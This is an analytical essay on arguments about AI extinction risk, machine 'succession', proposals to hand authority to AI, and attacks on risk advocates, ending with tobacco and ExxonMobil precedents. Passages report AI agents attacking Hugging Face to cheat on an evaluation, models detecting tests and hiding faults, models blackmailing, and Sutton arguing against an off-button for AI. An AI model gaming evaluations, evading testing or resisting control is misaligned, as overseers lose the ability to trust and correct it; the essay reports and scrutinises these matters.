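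The argument starts from the idea that people matter because they think, feel and understand. A machine that did the same would then matter too, whatever it was made of, and it might do these things far better than we can. Sutton told a Wall Street Journal essayist, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He said that most species eventually go extinct, and that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their disappearance would be OK. But he expects something to be preserved. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he has said, because he thinks understanding and consciousness could continue without human bodies.

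Sutton also compares AI systems to children. He says that a parent would not want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing, yet people simply assume they should be able to control AI.

He also argues separately that succession will happen whether or not we like it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with the most resources and power. A person could accept this argument and still think succession would be a disaster.

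The moral argument for succession depends on machines being conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. If they weren't, no one would experience what they did after replacing humanity, and Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession would no longer hold.

It is also unclear whether the winning machines would be the ones worth having. According to the Wall Street Journal, Page wanted to "let the best minds win". But if Häggström is right that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, the winner might be the machine best at seizing resources, and it might use them for something pointless. The essay calls this part of the doctrine a version of "might makes right".

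The comparison with children supports, at most, a gradual succession that people agree to, which is much less than Sutton needs. Parents accept that their children will outlive them and may surpass them, but not that their children may kill them. The charge of speciesism has a similar limit. If it is wrong to discount a mind because of what it is made of, then killing eight billion people for the sake of machines is as wrong as mistreating machines for the sake of people.

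Other supporters include the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent robots would be our descendants. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, hopes for what he calls a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. His standard is stricter than Page's because it requires moral value as well as power. Some members of effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible, say they have no special loyalty to biological life.

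The Wall Street Journal essay calls people with such views "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and says their position is niche but has influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told its author that such sentiments come up regularly when AI researchers meet for dinner. He had heard people at conferences say that having children makes a person too committed to the human species. He thought that few people really believe this, but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier has spent decades among these people, so his impression deserves some weight, but he named none of them.

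### The theory that an ideology drives the companies

Other critics make a broader claim, that AI companies are pursuing something like a religion. Cal Newport, the computer scientist who was shocked by how Anthropic's staff responded to Coxon's resignation, suggested this in the same essay. He was worried about AI agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. Newport argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", so he guessed that the motive, rather than money, was a "technological salvation ideology" that had influenced Altman, Amodei and many of their employees. He thinks they see themselves as prophets of a digital god that will "either heal the world or destroy it".

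Newport admits that this is a guess, but by the end of the essay he calls the companies "likely motivated by the anti-humanistic visions of an unsettling ideology", without adding any evidence about what Altman or Amodei believes. He also writes that the companies explicitly describe their tools as weapons, but neither of the employees' posts he quotes describes them that way.

Newport's case against the financial explanation is weak too. The persistence that helps an agent break into a computer also helps it finish a large piece of software, which customers will pay for. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). A company that wanted only to make money would have good reason to build agents that can work alone for days. And even if Newport is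 right about the ideology, people who build a machine hoping it will heal the world do not want it to destroy that world.

Newport borrowed the idea of technological salvation from the science writer Adam Becker, author of the 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Becker describes an ideology that treats every problem as solvable by technology, promises endless growth, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. In a review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) recounts that the book opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include immortality and robot servants for everyone.

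Yudkowsky's hopes are well documented, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. People with the same hopes can either build the technology or campaign to ban it, so those hopes don't explain why Altman builds it.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the most detailed theory of this kind in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The ideas of these movements range from plans to enhance the human body to the view that the far future matters enormously. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share some members and ideas, inherited assumptions from twentieth-century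 eugenics, and motivate much of the race to build AGI. Both want engineers to build systems for specific, well-defined tasks instead.

Some of the links are easy to confirm. Musk, for example, wrote in 2022 that a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, was "a close match for my philosophy". Any claim about the motives of thousands of engineers based on links like these is an inference. The seven movements also disagree about what to do. Effective altruists have paid for much of the research on how AI could go wrong, and many longtermists regard extinction as the worst thing that could happen, because humanity would lose its whole future.

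Torres has a good reply to that last point. Human extinction could mean that our species dies out and leaves either nothing behind or machine successors. Someone who counts those successors as part of "humanity" can sincerely promise to protect humanity and still be relaxed about every human being dying. Critics should therefore ask company leaders exactly whom they hope to save. But the ambiguity doesn't show that any particular leader is exploiting it.

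Torres (September 2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. This objection would apply whatever the companies' leaders believed about transhumanism or the far future.

### The November dispute over handing power to AI

In the autumn of 2026, people in the industry began to argue openly about whether humans should eventually let AI run things. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, lectured at Harvard in October on what he called the "silent consensus", the belief that machines will take over running governments and companies. He said people share this belief because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they "agree it is good". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as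 saying that he despised this consensus. He argued that those who hold it have overestimated how fast AI displaces people, since they would have predicted far more joblessness by now. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November, Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own.

An employee of a big AI company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that he expected a benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) also writes that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

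On 25 November Axios reported that such views were common at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She reported that supporters of this view cite self-driving cars. If the cars prove safer than human drivers, they argue, people should mostly stop driving. By the same reasoning, it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, to withhold control from an AI that is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters. She also described an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that presented a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

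Mills also listed remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion "absurd". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report.

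This distinction covers most, but not all, of the remarks that Mills collected. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI systems in a future economy might distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this as only one possibility, and said the systems' judgements could derive from human values, so it is hardly a plan to surrender free will. Still, The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and his reply would have been stronger if he had dealt with this one.

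Doing tasks may also be hard to keep separate from governing. If AI systems drafted a country's laws, assessed its taxes and decided its court cases, elected leaders might have little left to decide, even though each system was only completing a task. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

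Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with his other public statements. Mowshowitz traced the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considered it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and said other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. But Jan Leike, a prominent Anthropic researcher, has publicly rejected the idea.

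Nobody has measured how common the view is. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with higher support inside the companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before writing about it, so the figure is best read as an informed impression. Mills's "some employees" could mean a dozen people or several hundred.

Amodei's rivals publicly took the opposite side. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with" one. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman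 agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei's complaint has some merit. The public dislikes the idea of AI in charge, so an executive gains by opposing it whatever he privately thinks. OpenAI and Meta are also building systems that do more and more without supervision. But the complaint also applies to Amodei's own denial, which he published a week after Anthropic went public. Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence, and that the only real alternative to handing over control is not to build it.

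### How many leaders the evidence reaches

Critics often treat three different attitudes as one:

| Attitude | What happens to people if things go as hoped or expected | Who is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Would welcome machine successors | They may die out | Sutton, in his own words; Page, in other people's accounts |
| Thinks loss of control is inevitable | They survive with little power, or don't survive | The employee Teslo quotes; others Ball describes without naming |
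| Wants AI to govern, and govern well | They live under its rule | Some Anthropic employees, according to Axios' sources |

An employee who wants AI to govern well wants people to live and prosper. Extinction would defeat that purpose, so by Duff's test the employee does not intend it, and critics can't fairly say that such people want everyone dead. The view is still alarming. Katja Grace's survey grouped permanent disempowerment with extinction, and permanent rule by even a kind machine could count as disempowerment. Critics can therefore say that some people at AI companies favour an outcome that many researchers would regard as a catastrophe.

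Even Sutton doesn't quite fit the harshest charge. He says he would accept the end of humanity under certain conditions, but his hopes could still be met if humans survived alongside their successors. He also doesn't run a frontier AI company.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Musk has said that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", and that he would like to be alive to see the outcome even if it is bad. But he also supports brain implants to help humans keep up. None of the four is on record as wanting machines to replace humanity.

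Page is the most important exception because he remains one of the most powerful shareholders in Google's parent company, although he stopped running it in 2019. Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, has backed calls for a slowdown. Nobody has reported Page using his votes to hasten humanity's replacement.

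## Risk advocates accused of being a cult, a front or the Antichrist

Critics such as Cal Newport suspect AI companies of pursuing something like a religion, and the industry's supporters say much the same about people who warn against AI. Since 2023 a venture capitalist has called risk advocates a cult, a billionaire has linked some of them to the Antichrist, and President Trump has called their warnings a hoax. Reporters have investigated who funds AI advisers in Washington, and OpenAI has used subpoenas to look for hidden donors.

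### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

A week after the 2023 extinction statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He divides those calling for AI rules into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "bootleggers", who expect to make money from the rules.

The labels come from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains the idea with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers liked these laws because legal alcohol competed with their moonshine, but legislators might not have passed them just to please bootleggers. Baptists, who thought Sunday drinking was evil, gave legislators a respectable reason to do so.

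In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. Sacks later said much the same of Anthropic. Andreessen considers the Baptists sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it") but thinks the bootleggers usually win. He says reformers wanted the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

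The bootleggers-and-Baptists model is a good reason to ask who would gain from a rule. It can't show whether the Baptists are right, because a bootlegger profits from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales whether or not Sunday drinking does harm. Andreessen accepts this, and says bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". The model also applies to opponents of regulation. People who sincerely believe in free markets can provide cover for investors who would profit if AI went unregulated, such as Andreessen's firm.

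Andreessen then concedes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and offers two arguments about AI itself. The first is that a machine isn't alive, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Risk advocates replied that nobody understands large models well enough to rule out goals. A guided missile pursues its target without being alive. His second argument is that nobody has said what would prove the fear of extinction wrong. This is a serious objection, and the founders of the start-up Mechanize later developed it at length.

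But Andreessen finds the Baptists so extreme that he questions their motives after all. He suggests that people who build AI while warning about it are boasting, and quotes John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He also says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" and that concern about AI risk has become a cult, like those that expect a catastrophe and then a purified world.

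Some of this is true. Many risk advocates in the San Francisco area know one another socially and have relied on the same few donors, who until late 2022 included Sam Bankman-Fried. They do talk about the end of the world. Yudkowsky had also written in *Time* that governments enforcing an international ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Andreessen discusses this alarming proposal alongside the Manson Family, but it is about states enforcing a treaty.

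The claim that this social scene explains the belief is conjecture. Hinton lives in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, and both think extinction is a real possibility, as did many of the academics in Katja Grace's survey.

Andreessen supports the comparison with cults by inserting AI into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which "all things will be changed". The definition fits his own essay nearly as well. He too expects AI to transform society, promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", and calls developing AI a moral obligation. If the definition covers both him and the people he attacks, it can't show which of them is wrong.

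His point about salaries also doesn't show whether the risk is real. An engineer paid by a council to inspect a dam may want to keep her job, but if she reports a crack, the council should still check the dam.

Some replies to Andreessen also gave reasons to distrust him instead of answering his arguments. The newsletter Disconnect, for example, recalled that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor, gave a better reply in his notes on Andreessen's essay. Like Andreessen, Jacobs doesn't think AI will kill everyone, but he points out that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether it will.

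### Philanthropic money in Washington

Four months after Andreessen's essay, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying some of the people who worried about AI. According to Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute ran the fellowship, and its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

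Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put "AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda". He thought this might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy did give OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, though someone meeting a congressional adviser may not have known who paid the adviser's salary.

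Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. According to The New American, which quotes Politico's report, he also dismissed the idea that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Even if he is right, a foundation that decides which fellowship to fund has some influence over who gets hired.

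The New American also writes that the AI researcher Deborah Raji thinks Open Philanthropy wants a licensing system *because* it would protect the leading firms in its network. It quotes Raji only on the effect of licensing, which she says "concentrates existing monopolies". She may well be right, but that effect isn't evidence of what the foundation wanted.

If the network were a front for AI companies, we would expect it to support the laws those companies support. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has funded, co-sponsored California's SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

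Bordelon's concern that other worries will be crowded out is more plausible. A congressional office with only one AI adviser will hear mostly about what that adviser fears. The same would be true if a chipmaker paid the adviser, and a person can reasonably object to private money in government offices whether or not AI is dangerous.

### OpenAI's search for hidden funders

By 2025 OpenAI suspected that its rivals were behind some of its critics. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. Particle News reports that the subpoenas asked for information about donors and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the groups were not involved in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

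*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how one subpoena arrived. Tyler Johnston is the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI. On the evening of 19 August, his roommate texted him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents.

Nathan Calvin works for Encode, a group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed. He said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about the bill and was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's reply to the suspicion that Musk was funding Encode: "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him."

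Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

One of OpenAI's clues was that the chair of CANI, a group critical of OpenAI, lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC. The company's owners, an elderly couple, told a newspaper they chose the name because their street used to be called Tesla Street. The Decoder reports that the groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Nobody has publicly reported that the subpoenas uncovered money from either.

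OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk was suing it and owned a competitor. Its suspicion that Musk had paid for a campaign was also more specific than Andreessen's talk of a cult, and bank records could confirm or refute it. But OpenAI demanded every private message about SB 53, which went well beyond finding out who funds Encode. The search also hurt the groups, some of which said that insurers had refused to cover them. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. Even if Musk had secretly paid for Encode's work, SB 53 would have contained the same clauses.

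### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

In the autumn of 2025 Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist takes power over the world shortly before it ends. Journalists obtained recordings of the lectures. According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), Thiel said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist but is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

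Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him calling both of them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Thiel argues that frightened people will hand power to a ruler who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. He thinks the Antichrist will win power by talking about Armageddon non-stop.

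Part of this is true. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on superintelligence, which somebody would have to enforce everywhere. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Thiel's interviewer quotes a paper in which Bostrom says that dangers such as nuclear weapons and pandemics call for "effective global governance". A body strong enough to stop every country from training large models could abuse its power, and advocates of a ban ought to explain how they would prevent that.

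But Yudkowsky wants to stop only one kind of research, not all science, and he hopes that other technology will make people immortal. Gizmodo points out that Thiel used to fund Yudkowsky, so Thiel must once have thought better of him.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the Antichrist theory in a 2026 essay for the religious journal *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* that the legionnaires don't know whom they are serving. Thiel is therefore accusing AI safety researchers of being dangerously naive, not of wanting a tyranny.

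Lichtenberg also notes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles "everyone who would constrain his portfolio", though he allows that the theology may be sincere. His stronger objection is that the theory shuts down debate. Thiel's Antichrist seems kind and talks sensibly about safety, so a regulator can't clear herself by showing the same qualities.

Yudkowsky responded to Thiel's theology by saying he understood that authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's views "compatible with conventional Christian belief". He did not address the worry about world government in that statement, and it deserves a reply from anyone who wants a global ban.

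### Trump and the "hoax"

Andreessen and Thiel both accept that many risk advocates are sincere. Trump went further than either of them on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said a conspiracy against AI and data centres was pleasing only China. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), compared the fears to warnings about climate change.

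*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces part of this to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. Sacks had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

Rich donors do fund AI safety work, some former Biden officials are involved in it, and the warnings came shortly before the midterm elections. Some of the warnings were openly coordinated, such as the employees' letter in July. But a hoax requires people who know their claims are false, and neither Trump nor Sacks identified any. A plot against Trump's presidency also can't explain why Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013.

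Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense, but his question is a good argument for their sincerity. It also contradicts Sacks's claim that the leaders want regulation because it would protect their companies, since a rule that bankrupted Anthropic couldn't also make it a monopoly.

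In the same posts Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thought some dangers were real.

Altman had addressed the argument about China the weekend before, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI Question* that Trump abruptly ended a press session at the end of September when a reporter began to challenge him about the hoax claim. Reuters reported that by early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

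### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have as much reason as Andreessen to dislike risk advocates. But their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) mostly disputes the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because, they say, it reasons at length about immensely powerful beings that nobody has observed and makes no testable predictions. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares by calling them religious leaders.

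Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien goals and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. When people point out that present models are mostly friendly, the two reply that this is weak evidence, because companies train the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody takes this seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

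The example is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, very few of whom are poisoners. A chatbot that a company has trained to sound friendly would sound friendly whatever its goals were, so its assurances are little evidence of what those goals are. Barnett and colleagues have better evidence from how models behave. Millions of people use AIs every day, often giving them new tools, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

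A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay complained that it accepts only empirical evidence. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the problem of testing affects both sides. Suppose a bridge has carried every lorry up to 20 tonnes, and two engineers disagree about whether it will hold 100. The optimist's forecast is as untested as the pessimist's. This doesn't make their theories equally good, because a theory that fits any amount of bending is worth less than one that rules some out. The engineers can still test their theories by each predicting how far the bridge will bend under 30 tonnes and then measuring it.

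Several of the essay's other arguments could be tested in a similar way:

| Barnett and colleagues' argument | A possible reply | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution could shape people only through their genes, but training adjusts every connection in a network, so developers get much closer to what they train for | Training can control a model's behaviour without controlling the goals behind it | How models behave in situations very unlike their training |
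| When models blackmail, cheat or praise Hitler, their faults are human, not alien | A system with human faults and superhuman abilities could still be catastrophic | Whether such faults become rarer or more serious as models improve |
| AI will become powerful gradually, so developers can keep finding and fixing problems, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5 | A fix that works on a system too weak to take over may fail on the first one that could | Whether models behave as well when they don't think anyone is testing them |

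In July 2026, after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The attack partly supports Barnett and colleagues, who had named this kind of cheating among the most plausible future risks. But it is also some evidence against their claim that successive versions had made models "dramatically more controllable". Coxon's remark that models routinely detect when someone is testing them also weakens that claim, because developers can't fix a fault that a model hides during tests.

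Yudkowsky can't answer the charge that he belongs to a cult, because if he denies it, a critic can say that cult members always deny it. Even if he could disprove the charge, perhaps by showing how often his supposed followers disagree with him, nobody would learn anything about whether training gives AIs the goals their makers intend.

### The same argument against developers

Risk advocates sometimes use the same kind of argument that Andreessen makes about "paid doomers", as when they say that Altman calls the danger manageable only because he wants to be rich. Greed does give a company a reason to play down the danger of its product. But a greedy company would want to build AI even if AI were perfectly safe, so we can't infer from its greed whether AI is safe.

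Calling developers murderers doesn't help either. The accusation could be true only if what they are building is likely to kill people, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks AI is harmless won't be persuaded by hearing that Altman is a murderer, because they would have to believe AI is dangerous first.

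## Tobacco and oil companies, where evidence of motive did matter

The public had good reason to distrust tobacco companies about cigarettes and ExxonMobil about the climate, and both cases are natural precedents for anyone who distrusts AI companies.

### What the cigarette makers knew

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing fears about smoking, and hired a public relations firm. They promised one another not to advertise their own brands as less likely to cause "you-know-what", according to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). In January 1954 the industry ran full-page newspaper advertisements stating that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, and it kept to that position for more than forty years.

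The companies' own scientists thought that smoking caused disease. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never talked with a scientist there who denied it. In 1971 the company's president, Joseph Cullman, said on television that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations for the Tobacco Institute, an industry body, warned its president that critics could accuse them of making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes", and that the accusation might be upheld.

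The most famous line in these papers, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 proposal at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. Its author thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind that linked smoking with disease. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* guesses that the author was Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor. The company wanted to put arguments about smoking and health into its advertisements, and it tested some for its Kool brand on focus groups.

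The line is weaker evidence of lying than its fame suggests. The author also hoped to "put across the real facts about smoking and health", and a companion document calls the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". A marketer who had convinced himself that the link was false could have written both documents sincerely. A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, which SourceWatch also reproduces, is stronger evidence. Panzer described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". If he had thought the charge was false, he would have had little reason to avoid denying it.

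Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole some of these papers, which later reached Congress and the internet. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes one of them, in which Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer assessed the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking some months before it came out.

### The finding of fraud

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months and received almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she found that the companies had knowingly defrauded smokers for financial gain. They had suppressed documents and lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke and their marketing to young people. The appeals court upheld most of her decision, and the Supreme Court declined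 to hear further appeals in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The corrective advertisements Kessler ordered did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

The executives' state of mind mattered because fraud of this kind requires an intent to deceive. The D.C. Circuit noted that courts rarely have direct proof of a state of mind and usually infer it from the circumstances. Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that such senior executives did not know their statements were false. Critics draw a similar inference about AI executives, but Kessler could compare the tobacco executives' statements with decades of their companies' own research.

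Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler's conclusion that the companies sold a lethal product "without regard for the human tragedy" that resulted. She found that they were indifferent to smokers' deaths, not that they wanted them. By Duff's test they didn't intend the deaths, because their plan would have worked better if cigarettes had been harmless. Kessler wrote that the companies needed young "replacement smokers" because they lost customers when smokers died. She also rejected the government's accusation that they had deliberately chosen not to sell less dangerous designs. So even in the best-documented case of corporate deceit about a deadly product, the companies did not want the deaths.

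### ExxonMobil's private forecasts

In 2015 journalists discovered that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts were.

Supran and colleagues went through 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by ExxonMobil scientists. Twelve of these contained a total of sixteen temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists modelled twelve of the projections, often with academics, and took the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error.

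By this test, ten of the sixteen projections (63%) were accurate. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and when Supran and colleagues counted each set only once, ten of twelve passed (83%). In a separate version of the test, they allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the forecasters had assumed and the actual levels, and twelve of all sixteen projections passed (75%).

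A vague forecast can pass such a test because its margin of error is wide, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a "skill score". A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than predicting no warming scores zero. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%, against 69% for eighteen academic and government models. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while the independent models projected 0.19°C.

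In public, however, ExxonMobil's leaders dismissed climate models as unreliable. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Yet the uncertainty in the company's own projections was about 21% either way, close to the 16% that independent scientists reported, and the range never included zero human-caused warming.

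The case differs from tobacco in some ways. Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed publications, so ExxonMobil did not keep all of this research secret. The company circulated a 1982 briefing widely among its managers, but that doesn't prove what Raymond privately believed seventeen years later. The evidence here is also a scientific paper rather than a court's finding of fraud. Supran and Oreskes disclose interests of their own. Both have given expert input to lawsuits over the oil industry's conduct and supported campaigns to get investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Other scientists can still check their calculations, because the documents and the temperature records are public.

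### Bias without lying

Money can also affect findings when nobody lies. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. It reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
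|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Reported favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
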